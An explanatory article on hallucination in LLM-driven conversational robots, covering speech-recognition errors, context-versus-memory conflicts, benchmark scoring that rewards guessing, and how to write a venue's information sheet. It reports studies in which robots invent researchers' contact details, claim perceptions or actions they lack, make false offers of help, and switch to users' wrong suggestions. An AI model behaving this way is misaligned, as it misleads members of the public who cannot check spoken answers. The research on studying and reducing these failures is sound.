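# Hallucination and grounding in robot dialogue: keeping a conversational model within supplied context

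## What it means for a robot to answer beyond its supplied context

Conversational robots in museums, airports, libraries and hospitals answer the public's questions aloud. Many now generate their answers with a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. For each question, the robot's software sends the model its supplied context: instructions, information about the place and the robot, and the conversation so far. The model also has trained-in knowledge, which it learned from its training text and stores in its numerical weights. An answer is grounded if the supplied context supports every factual claim in it; otherwise it is unsupported. Researchers call a fluent but unsupported claim a hallucination.

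*Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (Axelsson, Reimann et al., 2025) describes a robot that a research team was preparing for trials on public transport. A hidden human operator was to type the robot's lines, a set-up known as Wizard of Oz. Typing a reply to every unexpected question would have taken too long, so the team tried a language model for those and gave it background on its role. In early tests, when the team asked the robot why it was in the vehicle, it consistently made up details about the experiment and the researchers. When asked who the researchers were, it gave names and email addresses of people who did not exist, with affiliations that a passenger would have found plausible. When asked what the experiment was about, it added research questions that were not in its context.

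The team had expected small talk or harmless filler. They told the model not to make up details about the experiment, but they needed it to handle questions nobody had foreseen, and they concluded that they would never finish patching such problems one by one. They went back to typing the answers by hand and put up with long delays. This is one team's anecdote, with no count of how often the model went wrong. It is useful because the listeners had run the experiment themselves and could tell at once which details were false, which passengers could not have done.

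### From a visitor's question to the robot's reply

In *A Case Study on the Acceptance of a Humanoid Robotic Head*, Heisler, Randecker and Becker-Asano (2026) describe Kim, an android head they put in three public buildings in Stuttgart. Its design is fairly typical. A visitor switches on a microphone, speaks, and switches it off. The speech recogniser Whisper turns the recording into text, which goes to the language model GPT-4.1 along with a prompt written for the building and passages that the software has fetched from a store of local documents. A speech synthesiser turns the written answer into sound, and another program moves the lips to match.

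The language model in such a chain receives only a transcript of the visitor's speech. Studerus, Zhong and Vonschallen (2026), in *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot*, point out that the conversion to text loses intonation and emotional cues. Recognition errors, however, are passed on to the model. Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to Robots*, tested four recognisers on eight collections of recordings and measured the word error rate, the number of errors as a share of the words actually spoken. It was 6 to 11% for accented speech and 19 to 31% for noisy recordings. For children with a cleft lip and palate, whose recordings included syllables and short words, it was 170 to 668%. The rate can exceed 100% because recognisers also hallucinate, outputting words that nobody spoke. The worst cases came from single words and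 disordered speech, which matters for robots because visitors may ask one-word questions such as "Toilets?"

Axelsson and colleagues report that one of them greeted a museum robot in a noisy room and asked what it could do. It replied, "I love you, too." The robot had plainly misheard. A model can respond sensibly to words the speech recogniser got wrong, but this reply didn't show what text the recogniser had passed on.

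A plain transcript also doesn't show who is speaking when several people are present. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka, where a microphone array separated two visitors' voices so that the language model behind the android ERICA could receive a dialogue history for each. *Conversations with Andrea* (Heisler and Becker-Asano, 2025) reports a more basic problem with Andrea, an android that ran for six days in the Mercedes-Benz Museum in 2023. Staff had to clear the chat history by hand between visitors and did not always do it, so the model could receive a new visitor's question along with the previous visitor's conversation.

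After recognition, the software assembles the rest of the context. *Next-Gen Museum Guides* (2025) describes a guide robot whose prompt has five parts: the robot's identity and abilities, its current location, the areas already visited and still to visit, facts about the artworks and their positions relative to the robot, and the chat history. The software rewrites the prompt each time the robot enters a new area, partly to keep it short, because longer prompts cost more and take longer to process.

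A robot's sensor readings reach the model only if someone has programmed the software to send them. In the system that Studerus and colleagues built for Pepper, a humanoid robot, the model receives a camera picture when a function requests one, and a touch on the hand arrives as a short written message. The robots Kim and Andrea also have cameras, but their software uses the pictures only to aim the robot's gaze. Andrea could therefore look a visitor in the face while the model writing its lines had no image of anyone, and visitors did ask, "Can you see me?"

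The language model then writes an answer using both the supplied context and what it learned in training. A listener can't tell from the wording which claims come from which source, and the synthesiser reads them all in the same voice. Training also tends to reward giving an answer over admitting ignorance. In Andrea's case, the median time from the end of the recording to the first spoken word was 5.43 seconds, of which the language model took 1.34. Recognition, synthesis and lip movement took the rest.

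Some newer systems replace the chain with a single speech-to-speech model. In *Conversation Coach*, Wu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs at Amazon on 148 simulated workplace conversations. The speech-to-speech model began to reply after a median of 1.4 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds for the chain. The chain was substantially better at keeping to its assigned role and instructions, and it kept nearly all of that advantage when the team swapped in a much weaker language model. Amazon deployed the chain. The result may not transfer in full to a robot that answers questions about a building, because playing an employee in a difficult conversation is a different task. But a robot that must stay within its context depends heavily on following instructions, and the chain also produces a written answer that software can inspect before anyone hears it.

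### A museum front desk with a one-page sheet

A hypothetical museum has a talking robot at its front desk. The staff have written one page of information for the robot's language model. The page lists the opening hours (10:00 to 17:00), a café on the ground floor and two lifts beside the main stairs. It also has a few sentences on each of four exhibits: a beam engine, a hand loom, a lighthouse lens and a tide-predicting machine. It has nothing on ticket prices, toilets, parking or the robot itself. The robot has a microphone, a loudspeaker and a camera used only to turn its head towards faces.

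Whether an answer from this robot is grounded and whether it is true are separate matters, and all four combinations occur.

| The robot's answer | Grounded in the sheet? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| "We close at 17:00," on an ordinary day | Yes | Yes |
| "We close at 17:00," on a day when the museum shuts at 15:00 for an event | Yes | No |
| "Augustin-Jean Fresnel, who developed this type of lens, was French" | No | Yes |
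| "The toilets are behind the café," when they are upstairs | No | No |

In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction, using "faithfulness" for agreement with the source the model was given and "factuality" for agreement with the world. They note that added material can be correct and even helpful, and that researchers tolerate more of it in dialogue than in summaries because they also want dialogue to keep the user engaged.

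Grounded but false answers are a risk for operators wherever the facts on the sheet can change, such as hours, closures, or a lift that is out of service. Comparing the answer with the sheet won't catch the error, because the two agree. An effective remedy is to make someone on the staff responsible for correcting the sheet, since each correction applies to every later answer based on it.

Unsupported but true answers are harder to judge. The visitor who learns about Fresnel loses nothing and may be pleased. But the staff cannot confirm the remark from their own page, and a robot that is free to go beyond that page can also give wrong directions to the toilets. A reasonable operator might allow general history but forbid additions on anything a visitor will act on, such as times, prices, routes and step-free access. In a hospital or pharmacy, the operator would forbid far more.

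### Four ways of going beyond the sheet

A contradiction is the easiest failure to demonstrate, since the line that refutes the robot's answer is in the sheet it was given. For example, a visitor asks when the museum closes, and the robot answers 18:00 although the sheet gives a different time. Ji and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination.

The other category, extrinsic hallucination, covers claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. For a robot in a particular building, it helps to divide these claims further, because some kinds are more likely to be true than others.

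Outside detail, like the remark about Fresnel, is about subjects that many public texts discuss, so the model may well have learned it correctly, and a curator could look it up.

Invented local facts concern one place, one organisation or one machine. Training text rarely contains them, so the model is guessing, and a correct answer is mostly luck. The researchers invented by the transport robot are one example. Another comes from *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a study of small talk with a robot. A participant asked whether it was the robot they saw when walking past an archway one building away, and it answered, "Yes, that's likely me." The designers had partly invited this, since their prompt told the model to generate further information about itself from a few fun facts. Robots will often face such questions. Heisler and Becker-Asano classed 1,608 of 4,436 visitor requests to the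 robot Andrea as personal questions, a group that includes "How are you?" as well as questions about its name, age and purpose. This was the most common topic, and the one-page sheet at the imaginary front desk doesn't cover it. Only 580 requests were about the museum and its cars.

The remaining failure is claiming abilities or perceptions that the robot lacks. In *NarraGuide* (2025), a mobile robot led 20 people through a geology museum over a video link. Two of them believed that it had correctly detected the coloured rock they pointed to, but it had made up the answer. Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026), in *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, attribute such claims to the gap between a language model and the robot's hardware and surroundings. A robot may also claim actions it cannot perform, as when the care robot in *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns*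 (2024) confirmed medication reminders that it could not set.

Models from the middle of 2026 still answer beyond their supplied context. In *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, Lee (2026) cast eight language models as assistants at venues such as a library, a bar and a park, without telling them what the assistant could and could not do. Lee counted both offers of action beyond the assistant's means, such as help with contacting the management, and statements that help was on its way. In the library scenario, two patrons quarrel over a book. When only one patron described the quarrel, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 made no such offers or statements in 100 sessions each. When both patrons argued in front of the assistant, the models made them in 92%, 100% and 31% of sessions, respectively. The sessions had no robot in them and every scenario involved a dispute or an injury,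 so the figures do not apply to a question about the café. However, it is ordinary for two people to talk to the assistant at once at a front desk.

### What changes when the answer is spoken in public

Text chatbots have the same failures, but their answers stay on the screen, often with links to sources. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) considered sources important for judging an answer but admitted that they might not take the time to inspect them. A robot's listener usually has no links to check. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), on an audio-haptic map for blind and low-vision readers, explains that checking a spoken answer about a place takes another device, another person or another trip, "and by then the answer is gone." A sighted museum visitor may be able to check a nearby sign, but has to think of looking for it.

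*NarraGuide*'s designers instructed the model to use only the provided context and reduced the randomness of its output, but it still sometimes invented answers when people asked about things outside its knowledge base. Participants could not detect the fake information. Eleven of the 20 said they trusted the robot's account, some of them because they knew no geology.

A robot also has little time to search for better information or check its finished answer. Studerus and colleagues put the acceptable pause in conversation at one to two seconds, but cite response times of 3.84 to 8.96 seconds for earlier language-model systems on robots such as Pepper. In Stuttgart, 10 of the 49 people who filled in a questionnaire complained of Kim's slow replies.

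A robot also gains some authority from its venue. At the Stuttgart tourist information, Kim sat on the front desk, where visitors go to ask staff questions and to pay, and wore an employee T-shirt and a city-branded cap. Suggestions from the host venues influenced the outfit. Heisler and colleagues did not test whether the outfit made people believe the robot more, but a visitor could fairly assume that the city endorsed what it said.

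A visitor may talk to a robot for only a few minutes before leaving. Median use of Kim, by people's own estimate, was five minutes. *Industry case studies of adapting TTS for smooth interactions* (Tuttösí, Ferrier-Barbut and colleagues, 2026) reports 263 observed interactions with a greeting robot at Lyon airport and feedback from 138 users. On flight-related questions, 65% rated the robot bad or very bad. That rating is weak evidence about accuracy, because the robot was often hard to hear even at full volume and most of the bad experiences passengers described in interviews were comprehension problems. It does show which questions people cared about. A passenger who walks to the wrong gate on a robot's advice is unlikely to come back and report it, so the operator may never learn that the answer was wrong.

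## Why a model answers when its context does not hold the answer

The one-page sheet at the imaginary front desk has nothing on toilets, so when a visitor asks where they are, the robot should say that it has no information about them and that a member of staff can help. A language model can give that reply, but it will often give directions instead. Part of the reason is how developers train and score these models before anyone puts one in a robot.

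### Training and scoring that favour a guess

A model first learns to predict the next word, in a stage called pretraining, and then learns to answer questions through further training. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that both stages encourage guessing. The team, mostly from OpenAI, released the argument as a preprint in 2025 and published it in Nature in May 2026.

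Kalai and colleagues base their argument about pretraining on a simpler task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can be used as a sorter by labeling as valid every statement to which it assigns a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that the model will generate errors at a rate at least twice the rate at which it missorts, apart from small corrections. Spelling is easy to sort because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model whose training text never mentioned a person's birthday cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

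For patternless facts like these, they show that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound depends on one-off facts because when many facts in a sample appear only once, many more probably never appeared at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

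The proof covers only pretraining and assumes error-free training text and a calibrated model, roughly one whose probabilities match how often things occur in that text. It doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable, since a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never be wrong, and later training can make a model give that answer more often.

But developers compare their models on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that scoring, a guess with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 points on average, while declining scores 0. Even a guess with a 5% chance does better than declining. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the 60% guess averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so declining is the better choice. In general, if a wrong answer loses *L* points, a guess with a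 chance *p* of being right averages *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points. That is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for a penalty of 3.

The table gives the average score for a guess. Declining scores 0 throughout.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
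| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The right penalty for an error depends on how much harm the error does. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. At a front desk, a wrong remark about Fresnel does little harm, but wrong directions for a step-free route could delay a wheelchair user by half an hour.

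Simple arithmetic shows that guessing beats declining under ordinary scoring. The larger claim, that this scoring is why models keep guessing, depends on developers choosing and tuning models by such scores. That is very likely true, but Kalai and colleagues only give evidence of what the scores reward, without comparing models trained under different scoring rules. For example, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined.

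They also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each error, Gemini's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

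Explaining the stakes to the models was not enough to fix the problem. They declined more often when the prompt stated a scoring rule equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9. But without the safeguard, all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

SimpleQA gives the model no document to work from, so it tests trained-in knowledge. Its results show that models generally tend to guess. When the prompt also contains a sheet of local information, the model's answer depends on how it combines that information with its trained-in knowledge.

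### Copying from the sheet and recalling from training

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), the network keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to these numbers through two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, so they can copy from the supplied context. Feed-forward layers work on one token at a time, and much of the recall of trained-in knowledge seems to happen there. The next token depends on the sum of these contributions. After "We close at", some attention heads may bring in "17:00" from the sheet while feed-forward layers add weight to the usual closing time for museums.

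*ReDeEP* (2024) studied this competition in models that answer from retrieved passages. In hallucinated answers, the feed-forward layers added more knowledge from training and the copying heads used the passages less accurately than in answers where the model had learned the correct information.

If particular heads always favoured one source, an engineer could turn down the unwanted ones. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) suggested that this could work. It ranked heads by their contribution to each kind of answer, then labelled the top 5% for trained-in knowledge "memory heads" and the top 5% for the supplied text "context heads".

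Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that these labels don't apply consistently. They gave Google's small model Gemma false statements about capital cities, either as a single sentence or as a coherent passage with supporting detail, and switched off heads one at a time. Two of the four most influential heads swapped roles between the two formats. Switching off one of them raised the probability of the context's answer by 13 percentage points with the single sentence and lowered it by 17 points with the passage. The same head can evidently favor either source, depending on what earlier layers pass to it.

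Combining interventions was also unreliable. With the coherent passages, switching off the best three components raised the probability of the answer the team wanted from 0.03 to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues' results rule out a simple "use the sheet" switch at one place in the network, though some decoding methods favour the context without relying on fixed roles for heads.

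Individual neurons have a weaker influence. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) switched off a dozen neurons in the last layer of the small model Phi-1.5 that they thought suppressed copying from the context. The model then switched to the context's answer in 2.5% of the cases where it had followed neither the context nor its training, and in only 0.4% of the cases where it had answered from training. Both figures were higher than for randomly chosen neurons, but they leave nearly all of the behaviour unexplained.

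### When the sheet contradicts the training

These experiments all use knowledge conflicts, which are easy to set up. A researcher writes a passage saying that the capital of Poland is London, asks for the capital of Poland, and sees which city the model names. Results have varied widely. In one study, models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time, and in another they followed it about 96% of the time.

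Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, proposes that researchers had been comparing three different situations, or regimes:

- The model receives a document and a question. Here the quality of the document matters most. A fluent, consistent passage persuades the model, and one with a crudely swapped name often doesn't.
- The model has already given its own answer and then receives a document that contradicts it. Here the outcome depends mainly on how often the fact appeared in training.
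- The prompt says which source to use. That wording can reverse the outcome in either of the other situations.

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 factual questions, each paired with a false sentence. Given only the sentence and the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had first answered from memory, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Facts about well-known subjects were harder to override. After answering from memory, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects but only 53.8% of the best known. When models were asked to answer from their own knowledge, the rate of following the false sentence fell from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

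One independent researcher did this work, and the questions are mostly about films, books and similar topics. Still, if a visitor at the front desk asks when the museum closes and the sheet gives a time, a recent model will very probably repeat it.

Other results complicate this. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told six models to ignore their own beliefs and answer only from a passage. All six did worse when the passage contradicted what they had learned. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, scoring about 31 percentage points lower on implausible passages that contradicted its training than on passages that agreed with it. But the implausible passages were odder than anything a museum's staff are likely to write about their lifts. One attributed the grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party.

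The wording of the question also affects whether a model answers from its context or from memory. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the capital-city experiment on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights). In Qwen3-14B, changing only the phrasing of the question moved the rate of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points. It therefore makes little sense to classify models, at least those of this size, by whether they follow their context. An operator who tests a robot with only one phrasing per question won't learn how it responds to other phrasings.

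Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that conflicts of this kind are rare in documents that real systems retrieve, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject their context. Her group also found that supplied text changed the models' answers less for facts that vary over time than for fixed ones. This matters for a museum's opening hours, which vary over time. The old hours of a famous museum may well be in the training text, but those of a small museum probably are not, so there would be nothing for the supplied hours to conflict with.

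### When the sheet has nothing on the question

When a visitor asks where the toilets are and the robot's sheet doesn't say, the answer is missing from the context. For a robot with a short sheet, this is a more common problem than a conflict. The conflict experiments apply only partly here, because they give the attention heads an answer to copy and measure whether the model uses it. When the answer is missing, the heads can copy only related material, such as the café on the ground floor. A model that follows its context 99% of the time may still make up directions, because using information in the context is a different ability from noticing that information is missing.

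Even irrelevant context can change a model's answer. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work in which an irrelevant passage made models abandon a correct answer learned in training more than 60% of the time, though this does not mean the models declined to answer.

A better clue comes from research on how models register that a name is unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many components, with only a few active at a time, so that researchers can look for ones with a clear meaning. The team sorted athletes, films, cities and songs by whether a model could recall facts about them or got everything wrong, then looked for components that were active for only one group.

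The researchers found "known" and "unknown" signals that worked across all four categories. A "known" signal was active for the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and an "unknown" signal for the invented "Turquoise Submarine". They then strengthened or removed these signals while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unfamiliar names. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the model decline almost every time, while removing it made the model decline much less often than normal. Strengthening the "known" signal reduced declining only slightly overall, but it could change the response to individual questions. For example, the unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it invented facts about him when the "known" signal was strengthened. The effects also appeared in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, though more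 weakly.

The "unknown" signal appears to work by reducing later heads' attention to the name, so that they extract fewer facts about it. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have described a related mechanism in Claude, in which an "I don't know" response is active by default and recognising a known name turns it off. They suggest that hallucinations often occur when the response turns off by mistake.

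This could explain some robot errors. If a visitor asks when the museum acquired its Fresnel lens, recognising the famous name "Fresnel" may suppress "I don't know" even though the model has no information about this museum's purchases. This is an inference, because Ferrando and colleagues deliberately excluded names that a model had only partial information about.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the half-known case. A side experiment used 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented for the test and others real but obscure, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries. Models were more likely to decline when the item was invented and more likely to guess when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure items leave some trace in the training text, enough to give a guess a chance of being right,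 while invented ones leave none. A regional museum is also real but obscure, so an operator who tests a robot by asking about a non-existent exhibit may get a polite refusal and trust the robot too much as a result.

The choice of model matters too. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested a panel of models with questions about named people and things, many of them little known. Some models often replied that they did not know, while others never did and produced a confident biography every time. This is a separate measurement from how often models decline when retrieved passages don't contain the answer, which belongs with the methods for making them decline.

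### How errors build up over a conversation

The questions discussed so far each stood alone, but visitors also ask follow-ups. Fan and colleagues built their main benchmark, HalluHard, to test how follow-ups affect a model's answers. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two more questions, so the tested model gives three answers in each conversation. Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge then looks up the source, reads it, and counts the claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the judge looks for invented software packages and functions, and marks whole responses rather than individual claims.

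The table gives the average rates, in per cent, for some of the models. The others included smaller versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The worst of these, GPT-5-nano, averaged 85.1%.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 76.8 | not tested |
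| GLM-4.7 with reasoning | 77.1 | not tested |
| Kimi K2 with reasoning | 80.1 | not tested |

These figures are not estimates of a museum guide's error rate, because the questions are deliberately hard and the demand for citations gives a model many chances to go wrong. The judge is also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, in a sample of about 120 claims. The models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released better ones. Within the test, GPT-5.2 without reasoning already improved on GPT-5, with an error rate of 58.8% against 71.8%.

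The effect of web search is more relevant to robots than the headline rates, because search adds text to the supplied context. On the research questions, search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. But 29.5% of its claims still went beyond what the cited source supported, as did 51.6% of those from GPT-5.2 with reasoning. This was partly because the models could not open PDF files and so had not read the papers in full. A robot's model can read all of a one-page sheet, but it can still make the same kind of error by attaching an invented detail to a real entry.

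In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose from the first answer to the third. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, since each new answer takes the whole conversation as input. As partial evidence, they measured the share of wrong references in first answers that reappeared later, which ranged from under 4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and one DeepSeek model to 20% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. In programming, the rates fell, probably because users moved from broad requests to narrow ones, such as fixing a single function. A later question is therefore riskier mainly when it asks for more detail on something the model has already got wrong.

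When a robot invents an answer, that answer goes back to the model with the next question. For example, if the robot has invented the claim that the toilets are behind the café, and the visitor asks whether they can get there with a pushchair, the model may reply that the way is level, since the café is on the ground floor. This second answer has some support in the context, but only from the robot's earlier invention. A check that accepts earlier robot answers as evidence would accept it. Staff sometimes forgot to clear the chat history of the museum robot Andrea, so it could even have passed an invention from one visitor to the next.

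Visitors can also introduce errors. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how 17 models respond when a user keeps making suggestions: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and 15 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. They turned multiple-choice medical questions into conversations. A model first chose between the correct answer and one wrong answer. At each later turn, the researchers offered another wrong answer and asked the model to stick or switch. In a second version, they replaced the correct answer with "none of the above", so the model had to keep rejecting the wrong answers to be correct.

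On MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, the models averaged 57.4% accuracy when they were given all the options at once. At the end of the conversation, 41.0% of their answers were still correct. GPT-5.2's accuracy barely fell, from 90.5% to 89.8%.

Models were less consistent at declining to answer. GPT-5.2 kept to "none of the above" through the whole conversation on 69.5% of the MedQA questions and 49.0% of a set of real clinical cases. GPT-4o did so on 41.0% and 19.2%, and the averages over all 17 models were 25.0% and 19.8%. Guo and colleagues also report how far these rates fell from a single-question baseline, but their baseline column for declining is identical to the one for accuracy. That looks like a mistake, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the rates at the end of the conversation don't depend on the baseline.

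Guo and colleagues then tested what happened after a model had declined once and the user suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. On the clinical cases, GPT-5.2 accepted 92.9% of the correct suggestions and 20.1% of the wrong ones, while GPT-4o accepted 94.4% and 53.0%. Qwen 3 32B accepted 47.2% of both, which Guo and colleagues call blind switching and attribute to a tendency to agree with the user. This may not be agreement, since both rates are close to 50%. Three Qwen 3 models of different sizes also all kept their first answer on about 6% of MedQA questions, which is about the chance of getting four heads in four coin tosses. The models may have been unable to handle the test format.

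A visitor at the front desk can prompt a similar error by suggesting an answer. If the robot says it doesn't know where the toilets are, the visitor may ask, "Are they upstairs, then?" A model with no information about the toilets should decline again, but the clinical results suggest that even a strong model will sometimes agree. The visitor will then mistake their own guess for the museum's advice. The clinical rates won't transfer to the front desk, because the medical questions gave each model a wrong option in writing and asked it to choose.

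### Causes that come with the robot

The causes described so far apply to a chatbot on a screen. A robot adds others, most of which researchers have only partly measured.

Mishearing is the most obvious cause. Speech recognisers' error rates are well measured and are high in noise, but there is no good measure of how many of a robot's wrong answers begin with a recognition error, so mishearing's contribution is only plausible. At the imaginary museum, a visitor asks, "Where's the loo?" and the recogniser writes "Where's the loom?" The sheet has an entry for a hand loom, so the model gives a fluent and fully grounded answer to a question the visitor didn't ask. Comparing the answer with the sheet would not reveal the error.

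In Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, spelling Michael Jordan's name with an extra "o" was enough to activate the "unknown" signal, so a robot might decline needlessly if its speech recogniser garbles a familiar name. If the recogniser instead replaces an unusual name with a familiar one, the robot might answer confidently about the wrong person. No one has measured how often either effect occurs on a robot.

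Noise and overlapping voices make such errors more likely. At the Osaka Expo, Lala and colleagues found that one person's voice leaked into the microphone channels meant for others, which made it hard to recognise two speakers at once. On one of their mobile robots, the microphones sat close to the loudspeaker and would have picked up the robot's own output, so the team added echo cancellation. Without such measures, a robot's software could record a companion's remark, or the robot's last answer, as the visitor's next question, which could plausibly lead to a wrong answer.

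There is firmer evidence that a second speaker can change a model's behaviour even when the transcript is perfect. In Lee's library quarrel, models began to make false offers of help once both patrons were talking. That effect was measured in text-based disputes, and it is unknown whether two parents asking about lunch and lifts at the same time would have a similar effect.

The persona probably contributes too. Operators tend to describe their robot to the model as friendly, knowledgeable and eager to help, and saying "I don't know" fits that character badly. The small-talk robot's prompt openly invited invention, so the instruction was plainly part of the cause there. The effect of the milder and more common "you are a helpful guide" is plausible but unmeasured. Fouilhé and colleagues found that small changes of wording can matter a great deal, but they didn't test personas.

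The need to reply quickly can also make hallucination more likely. A robot that stays quiet for five seconds seems broken, so designers choose fast models and turn off the slower reasoning modes. HalluHard found that on legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims without reasoning and 28.8% with a low level of it. More reasoning brought no steady improvement (33.5% at the medium level, 25.7% at the high one), and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every level. For some models, then, a short pause to reason is worthwhile, but a long one may not be. The study measured these results in text and did not test how people react to a robot that pauses.

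The software around the model can also cause it to answer when no answer is needed. A simple system sends every transcript to the model, including words that the recogniser has hallucinated. The model has to reply to them, and the robot speaks whatever comes back. Having the robot ask the visitor to repeat themselves whenever the transcript is empty or doubtful would remove this cause without changing the model.

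## Deciding what the robot should know and putting it in the context

A robot with no information about the toilets can only decline or guess. The museum can avoid both by adding one line to the sheet, but someone has to notice that the line is missing. To find such gaps, the museum can collect the questions visitors ask and sort them by the kind of answer they need. It can then give each answer a source and a person who keeps it current. This advice draws on several deployments, but no one has tested the method as a whole.

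### Collecting the questions

Before a robot arrives, the staff who answer visitors' questions know the most about what visitors ask. For the geology museum robot in *NarraGuide*, the researchers joined a guided tour of about 30 people and noted the types of questions visitors asked. The assistant museum director also gave them a self-guided tour book and a supplementary guide to the exhibits. These steps were sensible, but participants still asked about things outside the robot's knowledge base, so one tour is probably too small a sample.

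People also ask a robot things they would not ask a guide. Visitors most often asked the android Andrea personal questions. Heisler and Becker-Asano also counted 818 greetings, thanks and goodbyes, and 462 requests about language, mostly whether Andrea could speak German. Andrea had no stated purpose in the museum, which probably encouraged visitors to ask what it was and what it was doing there. A robot under an "Information" sign will probably get more questions about where the toilets are. Staff can therefore start with a list of common questions from the front desk and add to it from the transcripts of a few days' supervised trial.

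### Giving each question a source

The questions fall into five groups, which need different preparation:

- **Fixed facts** rarely change, such as the location of the toilets. Staff can write them on the sheet.
- **Live facts** can change during the day, such as whether a lift is working. They need a connection to a system that holds the current state, or a person who updates the text.
- **Questions about the robot itself** need a capability statement, which tells the model what the robot can and cannot sense, remember and do.
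- **Small talk** mostly needs guidance on tone and length.
- **Out-of-scope questions** need a planned refusal, with somewhere else for the visitor to ask.

For fixed facts, more documents help only if they cover the right subjects. *How to Make Museums More Interactive?* (Kucia and Grabek, 2025) describes a spoken assistant for an exhibition at the Warsaw Academy of Fine Arts. The organisers supplied 226 documents, including faculty information, art magazines and books. Such a collection could cover many questions about art but contain nothing on step-free access. Whether staff store the facts as plain text or as a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts), someone has to notice what is missing.

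*RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to handle live facts. A robot arm made coffee in a university building for 12 days and took 148 orders. A small language model sorted each customer's remark into order status, the robot system or small talk. For questions about an order's progress, the software answered directly from its record of the order and the robot's current step. GPT-4o-mini handled everything else. This meant GPT-4o-mini didn't have to generate answers about whether the coffee was ready, though the small model could still sort a question wrongly.

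If a museum has no such feed for its lifts, a model may take the entry about two lifts beside the stairs to mean that both are working. The sheet should also say that the robot has no information on whether they are in service.

Prices and closures need someone responsible for them, just as opening hours do. The ticket office might take prices and the duty manager closures, each with a deadline for checking the text.

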